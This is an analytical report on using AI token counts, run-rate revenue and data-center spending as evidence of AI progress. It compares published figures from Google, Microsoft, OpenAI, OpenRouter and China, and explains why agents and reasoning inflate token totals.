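# Token Counts, Revenue and Inference Demand as Evidence of AI Progress

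## What is a usage signal, and how does it differ from capital spending?

Companies that sell access to AI models publish figures on how much people use them. The most common are the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that the models process in a month and the revenue from customers. These figures are *usage signals* because they describe use that has already happened. The same companies and their suppliers also publish how much they are spending, and have committed to spend, on data centers and chips. These figures are *expectation signals* because the spending is based on expected future use. Observers cite both kinds of signal as evidence of how fast AI is progressing, but they are published at different times and can mislead for different reasons.

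### Tokens

Before a language model can read a sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. In OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022), a guide from the company behind ChatGPT, the sentence "tiktoken is great!" becomes six tokens:

t | ik | token | is | great | !

Each of the everyday words is a single token that includes the space before it, while the unusual name splits into three tokens. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters or three-quarters of a word per token, so 75 words make about 100 tokens.

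The ratio differs between languages, and it can change for a single language when a company changes its tokenizer. In OpenAI's guide, a nine-character Japanese birthday greeting is 14 tokens with GPT-3's tokenizer and 8 with the later GPT-4o's, a fall of more than 40% for the same text. OpenAI's *Counting tokens* explains that images also consume tokens, according to their size and level of detail.

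Tokens also differ in how the model uses them. It reads *input tokens* and writes *output tokens*. When a request repeats text the model has recently processed, the provider can reuse stored intermediate results and often charges less for the repeated tokens, called *cached tokens*, according to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*. *Reasoning tokens* are output a model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI leaves them out of the visible answer but bills for them as output.

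Suppose a user uploads a 3,000-word contract, about 4,000 tokens, and asks whether it allows early termination. The model writes 2,000 reasoning tokens and a 40-token reply. The user asks a follow-up question, so the model rereads the contract from the cache and writes another 2,000 reasoning tokens and another 40-token reply. A company could truthfully report this exchange as about 12,000 tokens, or as the 80 tokens the user saw as answers.

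### Inference, training and agents

Everything in that example is *inference*, which means running a trained model to produce output. Training comes earlier, when a developer uses large amounts of data to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

Developers run inference for customers, but they also run a good deal of it for themselves. *Customer inference* answers requests from outside the company, whether or not the person asking pays. *Internal use* includes staff using models to write code and models generating practice attempts from which later versions learn, and it brings in no revenue. Much of it falls under *R&D compute*, the computing power used for experiments, data generation and training, including the *final training run* that produces a released model.

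An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a web search and rereading its earlier work. Each rereading adds to the number of tokens it processes. In Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that a single query to a "Deep Research" agent, which searches the web and writes a report, uses about a million tokens. Two years earlier, by his account, an impressive ChatGPT query used between 100 and 1,000 tokens. Google's monthly total across all its AI products had by then passed 480 trillion tokens.

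### Run rate and capital spending

Young AI companies seldom quote a full year's revenue, because a year ago they were much smaller. They quote a *run rate*: recent revenue scaled up to a year, usually by taking the latest month and multiplying by twelve, as Willison (2026) describes it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reportedly uses a slightly different recipe, which Willison (2026) quotes from Reuters Breakingviews:

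run rate = 13 × (usage-based sales in the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription revenue)

Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, so the first term is nearly a year of usage at the current pace. The result measures how fast revenue is coming in, rather than how much the company has earned over a year. In May 2026 Anthropic announced a run rate above $47 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts its revenue for the whole first half of the year at $16.28 billion. Both numbers can be right, since a company growing that fast earns far more in its latest month than in an average one. But the run rate assumes eleven more months like the latest one, so even this usage signal includes a small forecast.

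*Capital spending* is money that a company spends on long-lived assets before using them. *The finances of AI*, by the industry research group Epoch AI, estimates that a typical AI data center drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The owner has therefore paid the equivalent of about 42 years of operating costs before the first customer sends a request. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that capital spending by the largest cloud companies would total $770 billion in 2026.

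### Two chains of events

Capital spending is based on a forecast. A developer or cloud company estimates how much inference customers will want some years from now, then raises money, orders chips, finds land and power, and builds data centers. The chips can process requests only once the data center has electricity, cooling and working servers.

How long this takes depends on the size of the investment. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that it takes about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, one to two years to build a data center, two to three years to build a very large one, and four to five years to build a new leading-edge chip factory. Satellite images and permits provide a check on the data center estimates. Among the giant sites that Epoch AI follows, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. After the roof is finished, Epoch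 AI assumes about another 150 days for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network.

The chain from use to reported revenue is much shorter. A person or a program sends a request, and the model reads and writes tokens. The provider counts the tokens, returns the count with the response and uses it to calculate the bill. The bill becomes revenue, which the company eventually reports. Subscriptions weaken the link between token counts and bills, because a subscriber pays the same monthly fee for a busy month as for an idle one.

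The last step, public reporting, is the slowest. Lipschultz and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, reported Anthropic's second-quarter revenue on August 15, more than six weeks after the quarter ended. Anthropic was a private company and made its finances public only when it prepared to sell shares to the public, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. Revenue from a request that a customer sent on April 1 therefore took almost seven months to appear in a public filing. The filing omitted the July to September quarter, and some readers suspected concealment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that 26 days after the quarter's end was too soon to have full statements ready to the required standard. By then, the press had already reported revenue of $16.8 billion for that quarter.

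| Published figure | What it records | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | Text and images the models have handled | After the use, whenever the company chooses to publish |
| Run rate | The latest month's sales, scaled to a year | Often within weeks of the use |
| Quarterly revenue | Three months of sales | One to several months after the quarter |
| Contracted future revenue | Customers' binding promises to buy | Before the use |
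| Capital spending | Payments for chips, buildings and equipment | Months to several years before the use |
| Computing commitments | A developer's promises to rent or buy capacity | Up to almost two decades before the use |

Anthropic's accounts show both usage and spending, and the two are badly matched. Roughly 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn reports that many of its contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". The filing lists the contractual part as remaining performance obligations. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) explains these as customers' advance payments plus sums under non-cancelable deals not yet counted as revenue. These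 totaled about $10.8 billion in June.

Commitments to buy are much larger. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion by November, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told an interviewer in February that trillions in revenue might arrive one year after very capable models or as many as five, and that building too fast on a slightly wrong estimate could be "ruinous", according to Fortune (2026).

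Very little of this would show up in Anthropic's own capital spending. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, against $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started. Other companies carry the capacity on their balance sheets, and Anthropic's promise to pay helps them finance it. A measure of the total financial commitment therefore has to include the contracts, but adding a tenant's lease to its landlord's construction spending would count the same capacity twice.

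Usage and capital spending also affect each other. Epoch AI expects investors to expand in stages and check the returns on each stage before paying for the next, so this year's usage shapes the next forecast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for computing power, and computing power makes better AI. Usage is also limited by the number of chips available to produce tokens. That limit may already be holding usage back if Epoch AI is right that demand is growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold.

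### Looking for an intelligence explosion in the accounts

One reason to watch these numbers is the possibility of an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI speeds up AI research enough that progress keeps accelerating. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as squeezing years of advances into months or less. AI systems take over a growing share of the research, which amounts to a larger and faster research staff, and the better systems they produce enlarge that staff again. The paper concentrates on software because a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. In the growth model of *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), higher economic output also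 pays for further research, and growth becomes explosive if this economic loop and the technological one together overcome the diminishing returns to new ideas. If an intelligence explosion would work this way, some trace of it should appear in economic data.

In 2021 William Nordhaus asked whether the world was approaching an "economic singularity", a point past which growth keeps speeding up, and concluded that it was not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators of such a change and prefers direct measures of economic impact to what it calls "leading, speculative indicators". In July 2026 it found no decisive evidence of a transformation. It rated two indicators as strong evidence, but both were continuing upward trends that are decades old, and six of the twelve were neutral. The list still includes an expectation signal, real interest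 rates, partly because people who foresee explosive growth would want a higher return for saving.

National statistics move slowly, though, and AI is still a small part of the economy. Usage signals measure demand for AI more directly. A paid bill for last month's tokens means that somebody wanted them, whereas a forecast can be wrong and a data center can stand half empty. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) says that revenue and usage "track how AI is already impacting the world". According to You and Bye, the world now pays almost ten billion dollars a month to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and they take this as a real-world measure of how useful the models are.

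There are three doubts about reading the figures this way. The simplest is that equal figures can count different things. "Not all tokens are created equal," as Interconnects puts it, and companies also count revenue differently. When a customer buys tokens through a cloud platform, OpenAI reports as revenue only the share it receives from the platform, while Anthropic reports the full price.

Usage may also be more speculative than it looks. A firm may run agents at a loss because its managers expect them to become profitable next year. Like the builder of a data center, that firm is betting on future returns, but its bet is smaller and it can stop sooner. Token totals don't distinguish its usage from that of a firm whose agents are already profitable.

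The last doubt, probably the hardest to settle, is whether usage tracks capability. You and Bye distinguish progress, meaning better models, from diffusion, meaning more people using existing models. They expect that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if progress stopped tomorrow. Capability can also improve before revenue grows, because developers use new systems for their own research before selling them. Chan and colleagues therefore warn that much of this research could become automated without outsiders being able to see it.

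## How many tokens do companies say they process?

Companies decide whether to publish token counts and what to include in them. Google has published a total for all its products several times. In October 2025 the venture capitalist Tunguz (2025) could not find a comparable series from any other cloud company. Microsoft, OpenAI, Chinese officials and the model marketplace OpenRouter have also published figures. Almost all the figures show very fast growth, but they cover different products and probably different kinds of tokens.

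### Google's total for all products

Google's published figures start at 9.7 trillion tokens a month in spring 2024. A year later, at its I/O developer conference, Google (2025) put the total at over 480 trillion "across our products and APIs". An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. In July Google (2025) reported over 980 trillion tokens a month, and in October its chief executive, Pichai (2025), announced more than 1.3 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). By May 2026 the total had passed 3.2 quadrillion, according to Pichai (2026) in *I/O 2026*. Two months later, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) updated the API figure but gave no new total.

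A doubling time makes these jumps easier to compare. If usage grows by a factor *g* in a year, it grows by *g* to the power *t*/12 in *t* months. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and 12 × ln 2 is about 8.32. Google's total grew 6.7-fold in the year to May 2026. Since ln 6.7 is about 1.90, the doubling time was about 4.4 months. The year before, the total grew 49-fold, a doubling time of about 2.1 months. For a shorter period, the number of months replaces 12, and the growth over those months replaces the yearly factor.

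| Period | Google's monthly tokens, start to end | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to May 2025 | 9.7 trillion to 480 trillion | 49-fold | 2.1 months |
| May 2025 to May 2026 | 480 trillion to 3,200 trillion | 6.7-fold | 4.4 months |
| June to October 2025 | 980 trillion to 1,300 trillion | 1.3-fold | 9.8 months |
| October 2025 to May 2026 | 1,300 trillion to 3,200 trillion | 2.5-fold | 5.4 months |

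Google's monthly token count grew by a smaller percentage in the second year than in the first, but from a much larger base. It rose by about 470 trillion tokens in the first year and about 2,700 trillion in the second.

Growth was uneven over shorter periods, though the monthly rates depend heavily on dates that Google left vague. Google announced the 980 trillion figure in July 2025, and Tunguz treated it as a July figure. On that basis, Google's monthly total grew by an average of 250 trillion tokens per month from May to July, then by only 107 trillion per month from July to October. But The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May’s total* reports that two Google managers, Logan Kilpatrick and Demis Hassabis, gave June as the month. Using June makes the slowdown sharper, with average growth of 80 trillion per month from June to October.

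Tunguz suggested several possible causes of the slowdown. Google might have restricted free users to save money, or run short of data center capacity. The ratio of internal to external use might have changed, or better caching and algorithms might have reduced the number of tokens needed. Rationing makes the token count understate demand, while efficiency gains can lower the count even if people use the models just as much. The slowdown didn't last. From October 2025 to May 2026, Google's monthly total grew by about 270 trillion tokens each month, more than in the spring of 2025 by Tunguz's dating.

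The contents of the total are also unclear. Google now uses the word "surfaces", which covers products such as Search, the Gemini app, Chrome and the Workspace office programs. Including Search greatly increases the number of people who count as AI users. Its AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a model, reach more than 2.5 billion people a month, many of whom only meant to run an ordinary search. Pichai's announcements of October 2025 and May 2026 also didn't separate input, output, cached and reasoning tokens. As the contract example showed, the count can be 80 or 12,000 depending on which types of token are included.

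Tunguz also wrote that Google combines internal and external use in its total, but gave no source for this. The one internal figure Pichai has published is for Google's own AI developer tools, which processed half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion a day in May. The May rate comes to more than 90 trillion tokens a month, or about 3% of Google's total. Including the tools would therefore barely change the total, although other internal work, such as generating data to train new models, could add more.

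### Google's model APIs

Google updates its API figure almost every quarter, so this series has fewer gaps. It gives tokens per minute, which need converting before anyone can compare them with the monthly total. A 30-day month has 60 × 24 × 30 = 43,200 minutes. The rate of 19 billion a minute in May 2026 therefore comes to:

19 billion × 43,200 ≈ 821 trillion, or about 0.8 quadrillion tokens a month

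| When Google gave the figure | Tokens per minute | Equivalent per 30-day month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 7 billion | 0.30 quadrillion |
| Results for the fourth quarter of 2025 | over 10 billion | 0.43 quadrillion |
| April 2026 | over 16 billion | 0.69 quadrillion |
| May 2026 | about 19 billion | 0.82 quadrillion |
| July 2026 | about 22 billion | 0.95 quadrillion |
| October 2026 | nearly 32 billion | 1.38 quadrillion |

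The fourth-quarter figure comes from the *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The April figure comes from Pichai (2026), *Q1 2026 earnings call*, and the last from Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The rate grew about 4.6-fold over the year to October 2026, a doubling time of roughly five and a half months.

In May 2026, the APIs could account for about a quarter of Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens. The same calculation for October 2025 gives 0.30 quadrillion out of 1.3 quadrillion, or 23%. Traffic from outside developers and from Google's own products seems to have grown at a similar pace, so neither accounts for the rise alone. If the APIs' share was still about a quarter in October 2026, Google's total would have been about 5.4 quadrillion a month, but this extrapolates from two data points.

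These shares depend on a few assumptions, including that the rate is an average over the day and that the 3.2 quadrillion includes API traffic. If Google measured the rate in a busy minute, multiplying it by 43,200 overstates the monthly total. The second assumption is probably true, because Google said in 2025 that its total included API traffic, and Pichai's chart from May 2026 continues the same line.

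Google has also changed how it describes the API series. Up to April 2026 the series covered tokens processed "via direct API use by our customers". In May and July Pichai referred only to "our model APIs", which might also include requests from Google's own products. The rate rose steadily across the change, from 16 to 19 to 22 billion, so a large change in scope seems unlikely.

Rounding also affects the growth estimate. Going from 22 billion to 32 billion is a rise of 45%, but Rijo quotes Alphabet's own figure of 40%. The rounded rates are consistent with 40% growth if the July rate was about 22.4 billion and the October rate about 31.5 billion. Over a single quarter, the difference between 45% and 40% growth changes the doubling time from 5.6 months to 6.2.

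### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's figures are for Foundry, its platform for building applications on models from many developers. In April 2025 Microsoft told investors it had processed over 100 trillion tokens from January to March, half of them in March. This was five times as many as in the same period a year earlier. In July it reported over 500 trillion for the fiscal year that ended in June, more than seven times the previous year's total, and said this was "narrowly" the tokens served by Foundry's APIs.

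Together, the two figures imply rapid growth in the spring of 2025. If Microsoft processed about 100 trillion tokens from January to March, it processed about 400 trillion in the other three quarters combined. The two earlier quarters were probably no larger than January to March, so April to June probably brought at least 200 trillion, double the quarter before. This holds only if both figures have the same scope, which Microsoft didn't specify until July.

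Microsoft reported processing 50 trillion tokens in March 2025, and Google announced in May that it was processing 480 trillion a month. The gap is weak evidence of which company's models people were using more, because Google included its consumer products, while Microsoft's narrow count did not separately list its Copilot assistants, which had over 100 million monthly users.

Two later disclosures counted large customers instead of tokens. Microsoft said on its call for the last quarter of 2025, quoted by Tunguz, that over 250 customers were on track to process more than a trillion tokens each on Foundry that fiscal year. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) reported that the number of customers running at a trillion tokens a year had quadrupled. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave no total in his remarks.

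Google also publishes how many of its cloud customers each processed about a trillion tokens over the previous twelve months. The count was nearly 150 in October 2025, 330 in April 2026 and nearly 500 in July 2026.

A count of customers above a threshold gives only a minimum for the tokens they used. In April 2026, 330 Google customers had each processed at least one trillion tokens in a year, and 35 of them had passed ten trillion. Together they had processed at least 35 × 10 + 295 × 1 = 645 trillion tokens, but the true figure could be several times higher. Pichai said in May that top companies were processing about a trillion tokens a day. At that rate, a company would process about 365 trillion tokens in a year but still count as only one customer.

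OpenAI announced at its developer conference in October 2025 that its API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute, or about 0.26 quadrillion a month. That is slightly less than the 7 billion a minute that Google reported the same month. OpenAI's figure doesn't include conversations in ChatGPT, so it can't be compared with Google's total for all products.

### OpenRouter

OpenRouter sells access to models from dozens of developers through a single API and passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model, so it can count traffic the same way across competing models. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports 5.4 trillion tokens in the week of December 1, 2025, and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Weekly tokens therefore grew 46-fold in just under a year, doubling on average every two months or slightly longer.

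OpenRouter's yearly totals grew more slowly. It processed 127 trillion tokens from December 2024 to November 2025 and 3.13 quadrillion in the next twelve months, about 25 times as many. The formula then gives a doubling time of 2.6 months. Both results are correct, but they differ because a yearly total includes all the quieter weeks at the start. OpenRouter processed nearly half of the year's tokens in the last eight full weeks. The 25-fold figure is the right one to compare with Microsoft's sevenfold growth, which was also between yearly totals, while the 46-fold figure is a better match for Google's monthly numbers.

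OpenRouter was handling 250 trillion tokens a week, or about 1.1 quadrillion a month, not far below Google's API traffic in October. A year earlier it was a small marketplace, so some of its growth must come from customers who previously bought the same models elsewhere or had never heard of it, though its figures don't show how much. The rise of agents explains much of the rest.

OpenRouter's data include the use of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The big companies' figures can miss this use because a developer may never learn how many tokens its model processed when an independent provider ran it. By late November, 78% of OpenRouter's tokens went to open-weight models.

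### China's national count

China has an official figure for the whole country. TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026) attributes it to Wei Liang, deputy head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. In a preview for a state television program, Wei cited about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and 140 trillion by March 2026, a 1,400-fold increase. If early 2024 means January, the increase took 26 months, and the figure doubled about every two and a half months on average.

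TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports more than 500 trillion tokens a day as of June, citing a Chinese technology site, but doesn't identify the agency that produced the count. If this figure measures the same thing as the previous one, usage grew more than 3.5-fold in three months, doubling about every seven weeks. Growth that fast is possible, since OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from 182 trillion to 250 trillion tokens in two weeks in November. But a wider definition of usage, or more companies reporting, could also explain the jump.

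In early 2024, China's count was 3 trillion tokens a month, a third of what Google alone was processing that spring. In June 2026 it was 15 quadrillion a month, almost five times Google's total from May. China has a huge number of users and many capable models, so it could really have overtaken Google by this much. But without a published method, outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from usage rather than from how tokens were counted.

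### Why the counts don't add up to a world total

Exponential View, a technology newsletter, had earlier estimated that the world was processing about 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. At its June rate, China alone would process 45 quadrillion in three months.

That overstates China's actual quarter, because usage was rising. Suppose it grew smoothly from 140 trillion tokens a day at the end of March to 500 trillion at the end of June. The average of a rate that grows exponentially is the difference between its end and its start, divided by the logarithm of their ratio:

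(500 − 140) ÷ ln(500 ÷ 140) ≈ 283 trillion a day, or about 26 quadrillion over 91 days

At its May rate, Google would add nearly 10 quadrillion tokens, bringing the sum to about 36 quadrillion. That would leave only 4 quadrillion of the world estimate for OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and everyone else. Growth may explain some of the conflict, since the world estimate came first and usage was doubling every few months. A more serious problem is that the sum combines figures counted by different rules.

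Adding these figures together would count some requests more than once. When a customer sends a request to a Gemini model through OpenRouter and Google runs it, the tokens belong in OpenRouter's weekly total, Google's API rate and Google's monthly total, which includes API use. A national count could overlap with company figures in the same way. TechNode doesn't explain whether the Chinese count includes requests that Chinese users send to models abroad, or requests that foreign customers send to Chinese models.

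How providers count repeated text could matter even more. Suppose an agent rereads 80,000 tokens of stored text and writes 500 new ones. A provider would record 80,500 tokens for that step if it includes these cached tokens, or 500 if it leaves them out. If China's count includes cached tokens and a world estimate doesn't, China could easily appear to use more tokens than the whole world.

The amount of text in a token also varies between tokenizers, as OpenAI's Japanese example showed. This affects token counts much less than caching does, but the effect can be significant for a country whose users write mostly in Chinese.

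Comparing a series with its own past avoids most of these problems, as long as the definition stays the same. Google's and OpenRouter's growth rates are therefore better evidence than ranking the two companies by size. China's growth rate is weaker evidence until someone publishes the method behind it.

| Series | Includes | Excludes | Leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products | Search, the Gemini app, Workspace and other products; APIs, by the 2025 description | Nothing stated | Split between input, output, cached and reasoning tokens; whether internal use counts |
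| Google, model APIs | Requests from customers' software to Google's own models | Use inside Google's products, by the description up to April 2026 | Whether the rate is an average or a peak; whether the later description is wider |
| Google, internal developer tools | Tokens from AI developer tools that Google's staff use | Other internal use, such as generating training data | Whether the all-product total contains them |
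| Microsoft, fiscal 2025 | Tokens that Foundry's APIs served | Microsoft products that don't use those APIs | Kinds of tokens; which Copilot traffic, if any, runs through Foundry |
| OpenAI, API | Requests from developers' software | Conversations in ChatGPT | Kinds of tokens; whether sales through Microsoft's cloud count |
| OpenRouter | Input and output tokens for requests through its marketplace | Requests that customers send straight to a provider | How much growth comes from customers switching to OpenRouter |
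| China, national count | "Token calls" across the country | Nothing stated | Which companies report; kinds of tokens; internal use; traffic across the border |

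## Why do token counts grow faster than the number of users and tasks?

A company's token count is the product of four numbers:

tokens = users × tasks per user × model calls per task × tokens per call

The total token count is the number of users multiplied by tasks per user, calls per task and tokens per call, where a call is one request to a model. Moderate growth in each factor therefore makes the total grow very fast. If all four double in a year, the token count grows 16-fold. The first two factors measure how widely and how often people use AI. The last two depend on how software completes a task, so they can rise a great deal while people ask for the same things as before.

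No company publishes all four, but OpenRouter publishes requests as well as tokens. Its 3.13 quadrillion tokens in the year to November 2026 came from 209 billion requests, or about 15,000 tokens each. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same platform, put the average request at just over 5,400 tokens in late 2025. At that length, the previous year's 127 trillion tokens would have taken about 23.5 billion requests. The 25-fold growth in tokens then splits into roughly nine times as many requests and 2.8 times as many tokens in each. Requests were shorter earlier in 2025, so their increasing length probably accounts for somewhat more of the growth than this split suggests.

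User numbers have grown much more slowly than token counts, at least where companies publish them. Google's Gemini app gained 350 million users in the year to October 2026, a rise of roughly half that took it past a billion, while Google's API traffic grew 4.6-fold. The comparison is loose because the app and the API are different products. In September 2026, OpenRouter's home page listed over 10 million users and over 300 trillion tokens a month. That is about 30 million tokens per user a month, or 750,000 English words a day, far more than anyone could read.

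Use has also grown much faster at some firms than at others, which averages don't show. The trade publication PPC Land reports OpenAI data, collected in a newsletter from the investment firm a16z, on the tokens that models generate for business customers. Between April 2025 and the summer of 2026, output roughly doubled at the typical firm and rose more than 17-fold at the top tenth of firms. These output counts exclude the text that models reread, though longer reasoning can still inflate them.

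### How an agent multiplies tokens

A language model keeps no memory of a task between calls. With the 50th call, the agent's software has to resend everything the model needs, including its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of earlier tool calls.

Say an agent starts with *c* tokens of context, and each step adds *k* tokens of model output and tool results. The first call reads *c* tokens, the next reads *c* + *k*, and call number *n* reads *c* + (*n* − 1)*k*. Adding up all the calls gives:

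tokens read = *n·c* + *k·n*(*n* − 1)/2

The last term grows with the square of the number of steps, so rereading soon swamps everything else. With a starting context of 5,000 tokens and 1,000 more at each step:

| Steps | Tokens read | New tokens | Tokens read per new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95,000 | 10,000 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 1,475,000 | 50,000 | 29.5 |
| 100 | 5,450,000 | 100,000 | 54.5 |
| 200 | 20,900,000 | 200,000 | 104.5 |

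Doubling a task from 100 steps to 200 almost quadruples the number of tokens the agent reads. Splitting the work among several agents can reduce that number. If ten agents each took ten of the 100 steps and never needed each other's results, they would read 950,000 tokens in total instead of 5.45 million. In practice they do need each other's results, and the messages they exchange to stay coordinated reduce the saving. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts these messages as a separate cost. Many agents also summarize or drop old material when the context gets long, which slows the growth.

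A real session followed much the same pattern as the formula. OpenAI's coding agent Codex worked for 52 minutes on a project that Willison (2026) gave it. It read 700,700 new input tokens and 32.5 million cached ones, and wrote 148,000, less than half a percent of the total. For each new token, read or written, the model reread about 38 cached ones.

### What OpenRouter's data show about agents

OpenRouter sorts its traffic by API key, the code that identifies a customer's software when it sends a request. Each month a classifier combines seven weighted signals into a score from 0 to 1 for each key. The signals include how often the key's requests call tools, how many tools they offer the model, how many turns each request contains and how much time passes between requests. Keys that score 0.5 or more are "agentic", keys below 0.25 are "human", and the rest are "mixed". In October 2026 the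 two main groups behaved very differently:

| | Agentic keys | Human keys |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 112 | 6 |
| Requests that used a tool | 80% | 1% |
| Median gap between requests | 8.5 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Average tokens per request | 86,200 | about 3,500 |

Input made up 99% of the agentic tokens. The formula can roughly reproduce the average length. If a 112-step task starts with 5,000 tokens and each step adds around 1,450, the average call has about 85,000 tokens of input. This is only a plausibility check, since a turn may not match a step exactly.

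EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) puts the agentic share of tokens at 8% in October 2025. The share was 19% by December 2025 and 79% in November 2026, though agentic keys made only 21% of the requests. According to OpenRouter, February 6 was the first day on which agentic keys used more tokens than human ones.

Agents account for most of the growth, but not all of it. Applying the December and November shares to OpenRouter's weekly totals of 5.4 trillion and 250 trillion tokens implies that agentic traffic grew about 190-fold and all other traffic about 12-fold. Roughly four-fifths of the added tokens came from agentic keys.

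Most of what agents read is cached text, but published figures for the share differ. PPC Land gives more than 85%, while the person who made the charts gives nearly 70%. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026) explains that the higher figure is a share of all agentic tokens and the lower one is an average over requests. Suppose one request has 2,000 tokens, none of them cached, and another has 100,000, of which 90,000 are cached. The average cached share per request is 45%, while the cached share of all tokens is 88%.

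The labels describe how a key behaves, so a person may still be closely supervising a key labeled agentic. The gap in request length is partly a result of the method, because a key whose requests contain many turns is more likely to be labeled agentic, and requests with many turns are long. The study's publisher also has a commercial interest. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026) notes that the payments company Stripe, which bought OpenRouter in November, published the study.

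A bigger limitation is that OpenRouter's data covers only traffic that passes through its own platform, which co-founder Chris Clark estimated at about 1% of the world's inference, 凤凰网 reported in August. The sample leaves out conversations in ChatGPT and the Gemini app, summaries in Google Search, coding subscriptions that connect directly to the model's developer, and companies that buy directly from a cloud provider. Aubakirova and colleagues call the platform a representative lens on usage, which seems generous for a marketplace whose customers are mostly developers comparing models and prices. Agents probably account for a smaller share of tokens worldwide than on OpenRouter, because the sample excludes consumer chatbots. But it's hard to guess how much smaller, because the sample also excludes coding subscriptions, where much of the traffic comes from agents.

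### Longer reasoning and answers nobody asked for

Before agents became dominant, reasoning models were the usual explanation for rising tokens per call. Aubakirova and colleagues found that these models handled almost none of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 and more than half by the end of the year. That share includes all tokens handled by models that can reason, and reasoning tokens were only part of it. In October 2025, The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* cited an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor. The article named reasoning as the likely main cause of Google's token growth.

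A 17-fold jump could explain much of Google's 49-fold growth in the year to May 2025, but only if most of its traffic had moved to reasoning models and they reasoned at that length. Google has never published how much of its traffic goes to these models. On OpenRouter, reasoning can directly explain little of the 2026 growth, because reasoning tokens count as output and all output is about 1% of the tokens in agentic use. Reasoning could have a large effect only indirectly, for example if better reasoning lets agents continue for more steps.

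Google's search summaries also add users and tasks to the count without anyone asking for them. Google doesn't publish how many summaries it produces or how long they are, so their share of its tokens is hard to estimate. If each of the 2.5 billion people who see the summaries in a month gets one a day, and the model reads and writes 5,000 tokens for each summary, the total is 375 trillion tokens a month, or 12% of Google's May 2026 total. At 20,000 tokens per summary, which is also possible, the share would be 47%.

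### Tokenmaxxing

Employers can also raise token counts by rewarding staff for using more. Workers in Silicon Valley call the resulting behavior *tokenmaxxing*. The best-documented case comes from Meta, where an employee built a leaderboard of the company's 250 heaviest users, with titles such as "Token Legend". In *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, Munis (2026) reports that total use on the dashboard exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that some employees left agents running for hours to climb the ranking. The top user used 281 billion tokens, an average of about 108,000 a second. At the average length of an agentic request on OpenRouter, that would be a little over one request per second.

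Meta's staff were using about half as many tokens as the whole OpenRouter marketplace, which was processing about 27 trillion a week in March 2026 by the count of He and colleagues. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the press reported on it.

In May, Fortune (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Amazon employees were also running an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to raise their scores. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely described developers at Microsoft and Salesforce deliberately wasting tokens to meet usage targets. By July, according to Fortune (2026), Meta and Amazon had scrapped their internal tracking, and an Amazon executive had reportedly told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

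Heavy use isn't necessarily waste, though. Meta's chief technology officer said his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. But a colleague whose agent used as many tokens rewriting the same file all night would rank just as high on a token leaderboard.

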